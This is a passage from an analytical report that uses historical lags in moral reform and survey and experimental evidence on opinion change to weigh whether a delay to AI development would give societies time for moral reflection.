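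For farm animals, the table covers only the case against factory farming, starting with Ruth Harrison's 1964 book *Animal Machines*, which described conditions on British intensive farms. The campaign group Compassion in World Farming was founded in 1967. Switzerland banned battery cages for hens in 1981, which is usually counted as the first such ban, but it took full effect only ten years later. The United States still has no federal law on how farms must keep their animals.

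These dates give the following lags, in years.

| Change | Argument to first law | Campaign to first law | First law to half of countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of slavery | 46 | 18 | About 145 |
| Votes for women | 103 | 45 | At most 67 |
| End of the death penalty | 99 | 18 | 152 |
| Legal same-sex acts | Law came 73 years earlier | Law came 106 years earlier | About 200 |
| Same-sex marriage | 31 | About 16 | More than 25 |
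| Limits on factory farming | 17 | 14 | More than 45 |

In four of the six changes, the first country to act changed its law 14 to 18 years after the campaign began. That country was by definition the fastest of nearly 200, and the campaign had often begun elsewhere. Campaigns within a single country usually took longer. British campaigners needed 46 years to get an act against slavery, American women needed 72 years to get a constitutional amendment on the vote, and German campaigners needed 72 years to get same-sex acts legalised in West Germany. The Dutch marriage campaign needed only about 16 years. American opponents of the death penalty have been organised for 181 years, and the United States executed 47 people in 2025.

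Most of the time these changes took came after the first law. Where at least half of countries have followed, reaching that point took most of a lifetime in the fastest case and two centuries in the slowest. The lag that matters for a delay therefore depends on who will make the irreversible decision. If one or two governments will make it, the relevant lag is the one inside those countries, but if most of the world must agree, it is the one in the last column.

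### What a delay would have covered

One way to apply these dates is to imagine a delay that began in the same year as each campaign and ask how far the campaign had progressed when the delay ended.

| Campaign | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 30 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slavery, Britain, 1787 | Commons votes to end the trade, Lords do not | Latest bill lost by four votes | Trade banned, slavery legal | Slavery over in the Americas except Brazil |
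| Votes for women, 1848 | No country | No country | No country | United States, Britain and France, but not Switzerland |
| Death penalty, 1845 | No country | No country | Venezuela and San Marino | A small minority of countries |
| Same-sex acts, Germany, 1897 | Still illegal | Still illegal | Still illegal | Legal since 1969 |
| Same-sex marriage, about 1985 | Registered partnerships in Denmark | Partnerships in Norway and Sweden too | About 20 countries | Falls in 2085 |
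| Factory farming, 1967 | No cage ban | European treaty on farm animals, no cage ban | Swiss cage ban in force | Falls in 2067 |

After ten years, the campaigners had not won the law they wanted in any of these cases, though some had won a vote or a partial measure. Within thirty years, they had won a first real victory in four of the six. Within a century, the campaign against slavery and the German campaign had succeeded, as had the campaign for women's suffrage in many countries, but the death penalty was still in force across most of the world.

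A delay that society adopts for other reasons would start at some arbitrary point in a reform campaign already under way, and it might include the end of that campaign. If a reform takes *T* years from campaign to law and a delay of *D* years starts at a random moment within that time, the chance that the law passes before the delay ends is *D*/*T*, up to a maximum of 1. British abolition took 46 years, so the chance is 11 percent for a five-year delay, 22 percent for ten years and 65 percent for thirty. American women's suffrage took 72 years, so the corresponding chances are 7, 14 and 42 percent. A delay of a century would be certain to include the passage of either law.

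Societies today are having many moral arguments at once, so some would probably be resolved even during a short delay. If ten independent reforms each had a 14 percent chance of passing within a decade, there would be a 78 percent chance of at least one passing. This supports short delays more strongly than the table does, but the reform that passes may have no bearing on the decision at hand. The calculation also covers only wrongs that people already campaign against. An error that only a few writers have noticed is much further from correction, since Benezet wrote his first pamphlet 28 years before the London society met, and Beccaria's book came out 81 years before the American society formed.

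### Whether change is getting faster

Philosophers disagree about whether moral revolutions are fast, as Klenk, O'Neill and colleagues show in their survey *Recent Work on Moral Revolutions*. Kwame Anthony Appiah defines a revolution as "a large change in a small time". Robert Baker thinks generations may pass between the idea and a change in how a community behaves, and Philip Kitcher writes that some of the standard examples were slow and "could also easily have gone otherwise". Klenk and colleagues suggest that both sides may be right, since the preparation can be slow and the final shift sudden. The abolition of the British slave trade fits this description well, because attempts to pass it failed for twenty years before it won a vote by 283 to 16.

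Same-sex marriage is the usual evidence that moral change is accelerating. The first law allowing it came 31 years after the Minnesota case, while the comparable interval was about a century for women's suffrage and for abolition of the death penalty. Twenty-five years after that first law, 38 countries, or about 20 percent of UN members, had same-sex marriage. Women's suffrage had reached about 20 of the 198 countries and territories in the Pew study, or 10 percent, 27 years after New Zealand's law. But many of those 198 were colonies in 1920 and had no power to decide the matter. Among the states that were then independent, the share was higher, so the gap in adoption is smaller.

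Between 1789 and 1945, about 65 countries ended large-scale forced labour, or 0.4 a year. Between 1945 and 1975, almost 70 did, or more than two a year. Since 1975 the rate has fallen back to about 0.4. Our World in Data links the fast middle period to decolonisation, which broke up coercive colonial labour systems in many countries within a generation. A rate that depends on the end of empires doesn't show how fast people reconsider their values. The later slowdown is partly to be expected, since few countries are left to change.

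Comparisons of old and new causes are also biased, because recent moral changes look fast partly when slower ones have not yet happened and so are missing from the list. A cause that people first argued for in 1970 can have its first law by now only if that took 56 years or less. If it took as long as women's suffrage, its first law would come in 2073. With six cases and this bias, we cannot tell from the record whether moral change in general has sped up. The record does suggest that a reform can now spread through rich democracies within a couple of decades once one of them has adopted it.

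The latest figures give little support to steady acceleration. Amnesty recorded at least 2,707 executions in 2025, the most since 1981, although Iran carried out four-fifths of them and the number of executing countries stayed low. ILGA World's *Pride Month* reports that the number of countries criminalising same-sex acts rose in 2025 for the first time in almost a decade, because Burkina Faso criminalised them for the first time and a court in Trinidad and Tobago reversed an earlier ruling that had decriminalised them. Salerno (2026) finds no net change that year because it also counts Niue's decriminalisation, but Niue is not a UN member and changed its law in 2024.

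Progress can also go backwards without any country changing its law. Mignot calculates that the share of the world's people living where same-sex acts are legal rose from 11 percent in the late eighteenth century to 79 percent, but expects it to fall because populations are growing faster in countries that forbid such acts.

### Causes that lost, and changes that reversed

All six changes in the table won at least a first victory, and most readers of this report will approve of them. Both facts bias the lessons readers might draw from the table. Suppose twenty campaigns start in the same year, five succeed after 50 years and fifteen never do. A historian who studies only the five winners will conclude that reform takes 50 years. But someone at the start who couldn't tell which campaigns would win should have given each a 25 percent chance of succeeding within 50 years.

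The second distortion affects the apparent direction of change, because people choose their examples of progress using values they got from past changes. Moorhouse and MacAskill raised this problem. A fairer sample would include successful campaigns that most people now regret.

The American temperance movement took 93 years to win national prohibition, from its first national society in 1826 to a constitutional amendment in 1919. Maine had banned the sale of alcohol in 1851. The movement relied on churches, petitions and moral argument, and drew in many of the same people as the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage. Americans repealed the amendment in 1933, but people judging the results of a delay that ended in the 1920s would have counted prohibition as a moral achievement.

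Eugenics spread faster than almost any other change in the table. The English scientist Francis Galton coined the word in 1883, and in 1907 Indiana passed the first law for the compulsory sterilisation of people officials judged unfit. More than thirty American states eventually had such laws, and the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's by eight votes to one in 1927. Sweden adopted its own in 1934 and kept it until the 1970s. Many supporters were educated reformers who thought they were applying the best science of their day to a moral problem. Their example is strong evidence against the assumption that time and informed discussion push values in the right direction, although the same societies later abandoned the policy.

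The US Supreme Court recognised a constitutional right to abortion in 1973 and withdrew it in 2022. Supporters of abortion rights see the 2022 decision as a loss, while opponents see it as correcting a 49-year-old mistake. Whichever side is correct, one of the two decisions made the law worse, so a delay of a few decades can end with worse law than it began with.

Britain passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, and the society that became the RSPCA followed in 1824. Concern for animals then grew for more than a century, while farmers moved animals into factory farms. This change needed no campaign, because farmers were responding to prices and new techniques. If factory farming is a grave wrong, it is larger than any wrong to animals that the reformers of 1824 were trying to end.

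Some of the causes in the table also suffered reversals. New Jersey let some women vote from 1776 but stopped in 1807, and Hawaii withdrew universal suffrage in 1852 after twelve years, according to Brewminate, a history website. Russia first banned same-sex acts nationwide in 1832, according to Our World in Data. Human Dignity Trust's *A history of criminalisation* reports that Portugal banned them again in 1886 and Spain in the mid-twentieth century, both after decades without such a law. Burkina Faso abolished the death penalty in 2018 and reinstated it in October 2026, according to Hands Off Cain's *Burkina Faso*.

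Some laws that seem to reflect ancient prejudice are fairly recent. Britain spread its ban on sodomy across its empire, and Outright International's *Global Map* (2026) traces the laws of 48 of the 65 countries that still criminalise same-sex acts to colonial origins or influence. Someone who measured moral change in India or Kenya only from the 1960s would see slow progress away from tradition and miss the earlier shift towards criminalisation.

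It is hard to say how common reversals are overall, because nobody has followed a random sample of moral causes to their ends. Among the six changes here, the countries that adopted a reform have mostly kept it. This is some evidence that widely adopted reforms last, though the six changes were hand-picked.

### Law, opinion and the choice of dates

The table dates laws, which can come well before or well after a change in what people think. France abolished the death penalty in 1981 while most French people told pollsters they wanted to keep it. In Canada the courts opened the way to assisted dying before there was a social consensus, as Third Bit's *The Evolution of Morality* points out. Lebanon had gone 22 years without an execution when its parliament voted to abolish the death penalty. *Global legal environment for LGBTQ sexuality and public health* finds that 28 countries with laws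 against same-sex acts did not enforce them in 2024, and that every country to decriminalise fully since 2017 had first stopped enforcing its law. In those countries the legal date marks the end of a change in practice that may have taken decades.

The date given for a legal change depends partly on the rule the data's compiler chooses. American states legalised same-sex acts at different times between 1962 and 2003. Our World in Data's *Same-sex sexual acts legal* (2026) uses the last year when regions of a country differ, so it dates legalisation in the United States to 2003 rather than 1962. Gapminder's *Legal Slavery* (2018) generally dates abolition by the first legal document of any kind, including a signature on a UN convention. Counts of countries that have abolished the death penalty also depend on the definition used. Law360 Canada's *2025 recorded execution count highest since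 1981* gives 28 for 1976, including countries that had abolished it only for ordinary crimes, while Amnesty gives 16 for 1977.

The starting date is even more open to choice. Christine de Pizan defended women's intellect and capacity for political life in the early 1400s, and counting from then would make the lag for women's suffrage nearly five centuries instead of 103 years. For animals, the possible starting points that Hill and Sevilla list include a 1635 Irish act against pulling the wool off living sheep (346 years before the Swiss cage ban), Rousseau's 1754 *Discourse on Inequality* (227 years before) and Harrison's book (17 years before).

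## Whether argument caused those changes

The dates of past reforms show how long each one took, but not why it happened. If Britons turned against slavery because they thought harder about it, a delay that gave people time to think might bring similar improvements. But if that change required a war, a slave revolt or a shift in trade, time to think would not have been enough.

Wars, economic growth and protest would continue during a delay to AI, so moral views would keep changing whatever the cause. The cause still matters because it is evidence about whether the new views are better. Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, proposes judging a change by the process that produced it. If a society changed its norms because it learned something, by correcting a bias or trying out a new way of living, that is a reason to think the new norms are an improvement. That reason is missing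 if the norms changed only in response to economic conditions, such as the price of sugar.

### The case for reasoning

In their book *A Better Ape* (2022), the philosophers Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell make the most detailed case that reasoning drives moral progress. They rely on what they call *consistency reasoning*, in which someone notices that they judge two cases differently, cannot find a morally relevant difference between them, and gives up the judgement that seems harder to defend. For example, a person who condemns cruelty to dogs might in this way come to object to how pigs are treated.

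Better information contributes to this process. People may learn what members of a group are really like, for instance that women do well in high-status jobs, or how much harm the group suffers. Kumar and Campbell think that well-informed people who can reason together will tend towards equality and wider moral concern. The philosopher Joshua May objects that nothing in their model makes progress more likely than the reverse. The dog lover, for example, could also become consistent by caring less about dogs.

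In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Rachell Powell argue that people who face disease and hostile strangers develop narrow, suspicious moralities, and that safer conditions free them to question their norms and extend their concern. If so, ten peaceful and prosperous years would do more for moral reflection than ten years of war or pandemic. Sauer gives individual reasoning even less weight in *Moral Teleology*. He thinks moral progress happens in institutions, which preserve the gains from new insights, social movements and technology.

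### Doubts about the evidence

Rehren and Blunden conclude in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* (2024) that nobody yet knows whether moral reasoning causes moral progress. They examine whether it does so directly, with enough people reasoning their way to better views to change society's view. Reasoning could also work indirectly, by persuading a few people whose views then spread through prestige, law or conformity.

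Some defenders of reasoning argue that it changes moral beliefs in general, so it probably changed them in the past. Kumar and Campbell support this with three studies of how the order of questions affects answers. In one, people judged two acts that would each save five people but kill one. Those who first read about pushing a person to their death rated the two acts more similarly than those who first read about killing a bystander as a side effect. Kumar and Campbell think the first group was trying to be consistent, but psychologists have other explanations. The shift was also only about half a point on a seven-point scale, far less than the change from accepting slavery to condemning it.

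Small shifts might add up. Eight lasting shifts of half a point would move someone four points, but if half of the accumulated change faded before each new shift, the total would never pass one point. Rehren and Blunden know of no study that shows how often people reason about morality in daily life or whether the resulting changes last. Rehren reviewed experiments that encouraged or hindered reflection and found that most had no significant effect on moral judgement. But almost 80 percent of the studies of reasoning he reviewed used life-and-death dilemmas, which may reveal little about how people come to accept equality.

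Other defenders point to past reforms that followed better information or public argument, and argue that reasoning explains the link. But a population can become better informed and change its moral views without the same people doing both. In a town of 100 people, 40 might learn how planters treated slaves and a different 40 might turn against slavery. People may also look for facts after changing their minds, and prosperity might make them both better informed and more generous. Even where information did change minds, it may have done so by arousing sympathy rather than through reasoning. Research suggests that contact between social groups reduces prejudice mainly by easing anxiety and increasing empathy, and less by adding knowledge.

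No historical case could meet these standards, because nobody surveyed eighteenth-century Britons about their reasoning. The same standards would also rule out confident claims that economics or religion caused the changes. Rehren and Blunden's objections are strong against anyone who cites history as proof that reflection improves whole populations. They don't rule out the indirect route, in which a few people reason well and the rest follow, and that might be enough for a delay to work. But prestige and conformity spread bad ideas just as easily, as they did with eugenics.

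### British abolition as a test case

Good arguments against slavery existed long before anyone organised to end it. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown, whose book *Moral Capital* traces the origins of British abolitionism, told 80,000 Hours that Roman and early medieval legal thinkers already considered slavery contrary to nature. Europeans discussed natural rights for centuries without extending them to enslaved Africans. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown compares this with eating meat today, which many people do despite knowing the objections. He thinks it is unusual for people to act on a moral view.

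New arguments nevertheless made some difference. One old defence held that slaves were captives from a just war whose captors had spared their lives, but by the later eighteenth century critics had made this look absurd. Brown says he now gives such intellectual changes more weight than he did when he wrote the book. Argument also had an indirect effect by converting Thomas Clarkson, who went on to organise others. In 1785 Clarkson entered a Cambridge essay competition on whether it was lawful to enslave people against their will, read Anthony Benezet's work to prepare, and won. He then devoted himself to the campaign, and Brown considers him its most important figure in England. Brown adds that Clarkson also wanted to make a name for himself.

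Religion gave the early opponents of slavery somewhere to meet and be heard. Quakers had no priesthood that could silence dissenters, and they already objected to violence and distrusted wealth. By the 1770s American Quakers were expelling members who kept slaves. But in Barbados, where sugar and slavery supported the whole economy, Quakers never became important abolitionists. The two groups shared a faith, but giving up slavery would have cost the Quakers in Barbados far more, which makes this about as close to a controlled comparison as this history offers.

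Walvin and Radburn, in *‘Slavery had gone unchallenged for two centuries’*, look beyond the Quakers to the wider public. Walvin credits a growing dislike of cruelty, encouraged by literacy, print and nonconformist religion. Radburn points to the evangelical revival and to a wish for national renewal after Britain lost its American colonies. Brown also thinks the American Revolution was decisive, because each side began to blame the other for slavery. Neither side meant to free anyone, but their quarrel made slavery look like a choice for which people could be blamed.

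Enslaved people hastened abolition by revolting. Gelien Matthews, writing alongside Walvin and Radburn, argues that the revolts in Barbados in 1816, Demerara in 1823 and Jamaica in 1831 persuaded Parliament that keeping slavery meant continual war. Abolitionists used the revolts in their speeches. Drescher (2011) notes in *Antislavery Debates* that the leaders in Demerara and Jamaica tried to limit violence and to negotiate, which strengthened the campaign in Britain. But enslaved people had been rebelling long before 1787 without persuading Parliament to act. The later revolts had more effect partly because a British movement was ready to take up the rebels' cause.

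The best-known economic explanation comes from Eric Williams, a Trinidadian historian who argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain ended slavery once industrial capitalism no longer needed it. Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that Britain abolished the slave trade when slavery was near the height of its potential, because the public demanded it and even though it went against the country's economic interest. His main evidence, according to the New York Review of Books, is that trade between England and the West Indies grew sharply in both directions from the early 1780s to the end of the century. Some historians still defend Williams's decline thesis, but Brown knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it had become unprofitable. A weaker economic claim holds up better, which is that India was becoming more important to the empire and most Britons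 could oppose slavery while giving up almost nothing themselves.

Luck decided the timing, since the two changes of power that opened the way for these laws had little to do with slavery. After William Pitt died in 1806, the next government included several longtime supporters of abolition, and it passed the ban during its short time in office. The Reform Act of 1832 then led to a Parliament more open to emancipation. If such openings come at random about twice in fifty years, a movement that is ready for one has an 18 percent chance of getting it within five years, 34 percent within ten and 71 percent within thirty. Two openings are too few to estimate the rate reliably, but the calculation shows why a well-argued cause can wait decades for its law.

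Brown told 80,000 Hours that abolition had been "very unlikely", yet in *Making Sense of Moral Change* he declined to call it unlikely and said only that it was not inevitable. In both interviews he treats the start of the movement as the crucial step, because once people had organised, they could keep trying until politics favoured them. He also holds that no country abolished slavery independently of British example or force. Haiti is an obvious exception, but British warships and diplomats did push several governments to end their slave trades. The worldwide rejection of slavery is therefore weak evidence that each society came to reject it through its own reasoning.

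This suggests that argument was necessary for abolition in the form it took, but far from sufficient. A delay could give people time to develop arguments and build movements, but it could not create the political opportunity or reduce what people would have to give up to act on their conclusions.

### Bentham's unpublished essays

Some arguments don't even reach the public. In about 1785 the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote a long defence of decriminalising sodomy, then punishable by death. He judged acts by their effects on happiness and found no harm in sodomy that would justify punishing it. *Does Moral Philosophy Drive Moral Progress?*, a post on the EA Forum, quotes the philosopher Peter Singer's explanation that Bentham kept his essays on the subject private because ridicule would have endangered his other reforms. The 1785 essay was first published in full in 1978, eleven years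 after Parliament legalised private sex between men in England and Wales.

The post concludes that Bentham's progress in philosophy and society's moral progress were "totally decoupled". A commenter replies that the case shows at most a partial separation, which seems right. Almost nobody read Bentham's argument, so the case cannot show whether arguments persuade. It does show that social penalties can suppress a good argument for longer than any delay now proposed for AI. A delay would do little for moral reflection if people were afraid to publish unpopular views.

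The same post offers the contraceptive pill as a rival explanation for later progress on gay rights. On this account, the pill, which US regulators approved in 1960, set off the sexual revolution, which in turn relaxed attitudes to homosexuality. That may help explain the speed of change after the 1960s, but it doesn't explain why France repealed its sodomy law in 1791.

### Experiments on individuals

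Unlike historical evidence, experiments can isolate the effect of an argument. For *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer studied 1,332 students in four philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. About half read an article against eating meat, could watch a short advocacy film, and discussed the topic for 50 minutes. The others did the same for charitable giving. Cokelet and Singer expected the first group to buy less meat, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference.

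The researchers had campus food receipts for 495 students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 percent in the meat-ethics group and stayed at 52 percent in the other group. In a questionnaire about a week later, 43 percent of the first group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 percent of the second. The researchers estimated that the effect on purchases lasted at least several weeks. But all the assistants who taught the meat classes were vegetarians, so students might have responded to their example or to the film.

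In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) therefore used teachers with varied diets and showed the film to only half the classes. Agreement that factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 to 54 percent, with no difference between students who saw the film and those who did not. Among 113 students with usable receipts, meat's share of larger purchases fell from 51 to 42 percent, while it did not change among 226 students outside the courses. In a University of Kansas press release about the first study, quoted by the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Cokelet called the result evidence that reason can be "in the driver's seat for some people". The second study makes that reading more plausible, though a class discussion still mixes argument with social influence. The pandemic prevented longer follow-up.

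The evidence on how long an argument's effects last is mixed. Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante gave economics students a talk of about 55 minutes on meat, health and the climate. Schwitzgebel and colleagues report that meat then fell from about 58 to 54 percent of the students' purchases, but returned to roughly its old level by the end of the academic year. But in a 2023 article, the same economists reported that such a talk had reduced students' meat consumption for three years. Stated intentions are poor evidence of what people eat. Mathur, Peacock and colleagues (2021) tested a 20-minute documentary and found that even very large changes in what viewers intended to eat did not change what they ate.

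The meat studies also tested an easy case. Schwitzgebel and colleagues chose the topic because student opinion on it was unsettled and because most philosophers who write about it favour eating less factory-farmed meat. They expected any effect to run in one direction, and said that students might move in different directions on a more contentious question. Their results therefore can't show that reflection would bring people together on questions where experts disagree.

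Tests of arguments for giving to charity have produced less consistent results. Lindauer and colleagues (2020) found that Singer's argument that we should help distant strangers just as we would save a child drowning in front of us raised donations about as much as a picture of a child in need. Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Christopher McVey ran a contest for arguments in favor of giving, in which participants had a chance of winning $10 and could promise part of it to charity. Those who read the winning argument promised $3.98 on average, compared with $2.58 in the control group. But in later experiments with Joshua May, Schwitzgebel and McVey found that a story about one child raised giving more reliably than an argument did. These studies measured a single choice about a few dollars, minutes after people finished reading, so they cannot show that anyone's values changed permanently.

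Deep canvassing has better evidence of lasting effects, but it relies less on argument. Canvassers listen without judging, exchange personal stories and invite voters to remember times when they were treated badly for being different. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla (2016) tested ten-minute conversations about transgender people with voters in Miami, while a control group discussed recycling. Prejudice against transgender people fell by more than Americans' average prejudice against gay people had fallen between 1998 and 2012, and the reduction was still there three months later. The sample was 501 people who came to the door, out of more than 68,000 voters first contacted by post.

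Kalla and Broockman's three later experiments (2020) involved 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters. In the experiment that compared methods, arguments alone had no effect on attitudes to immigrants. Conversations that added an exchange of stories had a small effect that lasted at least four months. The effect was 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. This result is the most direct evidence against relying on argument alone. However, a lasting change in attitudes doesn't show that the new view is correct, since canvassers with the opposite aim could exchange stories too.

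Random assignment in these trials shows what caused the change in the people studied, but not what would happen if everyone heard arguments from all sides for years. A society might change more than the trials suggest, because people who change their minds influence their friends, or less, because opponents would respond.

### Predicting opinion from the available arguments

In *The connection between moral positions and moral arguments drives opinion change* (2019), Pontus Strimling and colleagues studied opinion change at the level of society. They began with the finding that American liberals respond mainly to arguments about harm and fairness, while conservatives also respond to arguments about loyalty, authority and purity. Harm and fairness arguments can therefore persuade almost everyone. The researchers predicted that positions with better arguments of these two kinds would gain support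 among both liberals and conservatives, and would gain it faster when the arguments were stronger.

The researchers tested this by asking people which kinds of argument fitted each side of a range of moral questions, then comparing the answers with 44 years of American polling. The predictions were highly accurate, including for the unusually fast change on gay rights.

In a simplified model of this process during a delay, one person in ten reconsiders a question each year and adopts the side favoured by the next argument they find acceptable. If 70 percent of the arguments people find acceptable favour reform, support that starts at 20 percent reaches 53 percent after ten years and 68 percent after thirty. If only 55 percent favour reform, support reaches 43 percent after ten years and 54 percent after thirty. In both cases, most of the change comes in the first decade or two, and support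 levels off at the percentage of acceptable arguments that favour reform.

Unlike the experiments, this study covers the timescale and population that matter for a delay, but it shows only a correlation. People judged the arguments after most of the opinion change had happened. They may associate gay rights with fairness because campaigners spent decades making that case, so a position's success would partly explain its score. If the model is right, arguments steer public opinion, but towards whatever most people find persuasive. Someone who thinks authority or purity has real moral weight would regard the same trend as a growing mistake. The model also implies that opinion will barely move where both sides have equally good arguments about harm and fairness, however long people are given.

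## What decades of opinion surveys show

The share of adults who change their minds in an ordinary decade can help us judge what ten years of reflection could do. The General Social Survey (GSS) has covered the United States since 1972, and the World Values Survey has covered dozens of countries since 1981. Panel surveys track the same people over time. The results suggest that most adults' moral views change very little. Much of the change in a society's average view comes from adults dying and young people turning 18, though attitudes to homosexuality are a large exception.

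### Two routes to a new average

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, report that more than 40 percent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage in 1972, but so few did three decades later that the General Social Survey dropped the question. Either many people had changed their minds, or most of the change came from younger cohorts replacing older ones. Vaisey (2023), in *How common is opinion change*, estimates that cohort replacement accounts for about 85 percent of the change.

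The two routes add up exactly. Take a population of constant size in which a share *r* of adults dies over some period and the same number of young people reaches adulthood. The remaining 1 − *r* are adults throughout. Then:

change in the average = *r* × (entrants' average − leavers' average) + (1 − *r*) × (average change among those who stayed)

The leavers' average is taken from their views at the start of the period, and the entrants' average from their views at the end. If adult life lasts about 60 years, roughly 1.7 percent of adults leave each year and as many enter. The table applies this rate to two questions, one on which entrants are 40 points more favourable than leavers and one on which they are 10 points more favourable. In the last column, the people who stay also become half a point more favourable each year. All the figures are illustrative.

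| Years | Adults replaced | Shift with a 40-point gap | Shift with a 10-point gap | 40-point gap, and stayers also move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.5% | 3 points | 1 point | 6 points |
| 10 | 17% | 7 points | 2 points | 11 points |
| 30 | 51% | 20 points | 5 points | 28 points |

A 40-point gap is large. For example, 80 percent of new adults might accept something that only 40 percent of the people now dying accept. Even so, five years of replacement shifts the average by about the margin of error of an ordinary poll. After thirty years half the adults are new, but the people in charge may still come from the older half. Someone who turns 18 in the first year of a thirty-year delay will be 48 when it ends, and many heads of government are older than that.

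Generational replacement moves average opinion towards whatever the young think, and it has no effect if they agree with the old. Change that comes through replacement may still result from reflection. If a good argument persuades mainly people under 25, its effect will look like a difference between generations and will take decades to show fully in the population average.

### Following the same people

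Kiley and Vaisey compared two accounts of how adults hold opinions. In the *active updating* model, a person's answer to a question is their previous answer plus the effect of whatever has happened since, so each change carries over to the next answer. In the *settled dispositions* model, each person has a fixed baseline, usually formed in youth. Events can move an answer away from it for a while, but the next answer starts from the same baseline.

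Two interviews can't separate these models, because a changed answer looks the same in both. With three interviews they make different predictions. Suppose a woman says yes in the first interview and no in the second. If she has updated, her third answer should resemble her second. If she was wavering or misread the question, her third answer is as likely to match the first. Kiley and Vaisey therefore estimated

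expected third answer = α + φβ × (second answer) + (1 − φ)β × (first answer)

where α is a constant and β measures how predictable people's answers are overall. A φ of 0.5 means that the first and second answers predict the third equally well, as settled dispositions would imply. The closer φ comes to 1, the stronger the evidence of updating.

They applied this to 183 GSS questions from panels that ran between 2006 and 2014, in which interviewers questioned the same people three times, about two years apart. They found no sign of updating on 75 questions (about 40 percent) and weak signs on most of the others, with φ usually between 0.5 and 0.6.

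One question was whether a woman should be able to have a legal abortion if she became pregnant through rape. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all 257 had been wavering around a fixed view, about half, or 129, would have repeated their new answer in the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey take the difference of 18 people, less than 1 percent of the sample, as the evidence of lasting change. This is probably too low, because it counts the people who really changed among the waverers. If lasting changers always repeat their new answer and the others who switched do so half the time, 37 people, or 1.6 percent of the sample, changed for good.

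Kiley and Vaisey counted lasting change in less than 1 percent of people on most questions and no more than 5 percent on any. A rate of 1 percent every two years would add up to 5 percent of adults in a decade, which could rival replacement if all of them moved the same way. But some move in opposite directions and cancel each other out. The rate assumed earlier in the model of persuasion by argument, one person in ten reconsidering each year, looks far too high for most questions.

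Age made a clear difference on only 22 questions. Young people updated more on most of these, and on some, including whether doctors should let terminally ill patients die, people over 30 showed no sign of updating. Older people updated more on eight questions. One was whether ageing parents should live with their children, which many people don't think about until their parents grow old. Adults may be more willing to reconsider a question once it becomes a practical problem for them, which gives some reason to expect opinions on AI to change more in the coming years than opinions on older disputes.

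Keskintürk (2025), in *Generational Imprints*, recorded a difference between generations as it formed. He used three surveys from 2016 to 2022 to compare White Americans' attitudes to the police before and after the killing of George Floyd in 2020 and the protests that followed. Younger people's attitudes changed more than older people's, and most of the change was among Democrats and independents. If young people keep such views, a single dramatic event during a delay could influence a society for half a century, even if people drew the wrong lesson from it.

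In Kiley and Vaisey's method, a moral awakening shared by the whole population could look like no updating at all. If everyone's views shifted by the same amount in the same direction, the constant α would absorb the shift and φ would not reflect it.

Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, partly answer this worry. They analysed the same 183 questions separately in each of the three GSS panels, which gave 536 datasets. For each dataset they compared six models, some of which let the population's average move between interviews. Models of settled dispositions fitted best in 71 percent of cases and models of updating in 16 percent, while the rest were unclear. A very simple model, in which nobody updates and the average stays constant, fitted 83 percent of the datasets acceptably. Large shared shifts were therefore rare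 in those years, at least over four-year periods.

Answers to sixty-nine questions fit settled dispositions better than updating in all three panels. Answers to only three fit updating better in all three: whether people read a newspaper, whether they had a gun at home and how often they went to a bar. These are habits and possessions, which tend to persist. A person who buys a gun usually still has it two years later, but a person who changes their mind about a moral question may have nothing to keep them from changing back.

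### Longer panels and smaller disagreements

Four years may be too short to detect slow change in people. In *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), the sociologist Lersch analysed 428 measures of attitudes, values and habits from six panel surveys in five countries. Some of the surveys had followed people for decades. Lersch's model, in which each person follows their own straight line up or down over the years, fitted best for 297 of the measures. A model of settled dispositions fitted best for 112, and a model of active updating for none. Lersch concluded that people keep changing in lasting ways throughout life.

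The changes in Lersch's study were small, which makes them weaker evidence against Kiley and Vaisey than they first appear. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, put the average change at about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, a standard deviation is 50 percentage points, so this would be a shift of 3.5 points if everybody moved the same way. That is half the shift that ten years of replacement would produce with a 40-point gap.

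Edelmann and colleagues think the dispute arose because both sides counted the questions that showed any detectable change. With enough people and enough years, researchers will find a little change on almost every question. Edelmann and colleagues instead measured the amount of change, on 609 questions from seven panels in Australia, Britain, Germany, Switzerland and the United States. Leaving aside random fluctuation, they divided the variation in people's answers into stable differences between people and lasting change within them. Lasting change made up about 9 percent of this variation on the typical question and never more than 26 percent. It was largest on subjects such as confidence in particular leaders or a person's own finances, and among the smallest on religious identity, gender roles and civil liberties.

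The 9 percent describes where differences between people come from, and doesn't measure how much of a society's change over time comes from people changing their minds. If every adult became five points more tolerant, the whole shift would come from people changing their minds, yet it might be a tiny part of the variation in a country where people already differed greatly.

Edelmann and colleagues also compared Americans with and without a college degree. On more than 80 percent of 183 questions, change within individuals accounted for less of the variation in answers among graduates than among non-graduates. For whether people call themselves liberal or conservative, the share was almost four times as high among those without a degree. The researchers suggest that college settles people's views more than it opens them to new information. Graduates may also have done more of their thinking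 already and have less left to revise. Either explanation gives reason to doubt that a better-educated public would use a delay to change its mind, since graduates have more practice in handling arguments but changed less.

### Topics that are hard to discuss

These panels come from a few rich Western countries. *Opinions on Hard-to-Discuss Topics Change More via Cohort Replacement* (Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey, 2024) covers 56 World Values Survey questions in a wider range of countries: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Japan, Mexico, South Africa, Sweden and the United States, between 1981 and 2020. The survey draws a new sample each time, so researchers can't use it to follow individuals, but they can compare people born in the same year across several decades.

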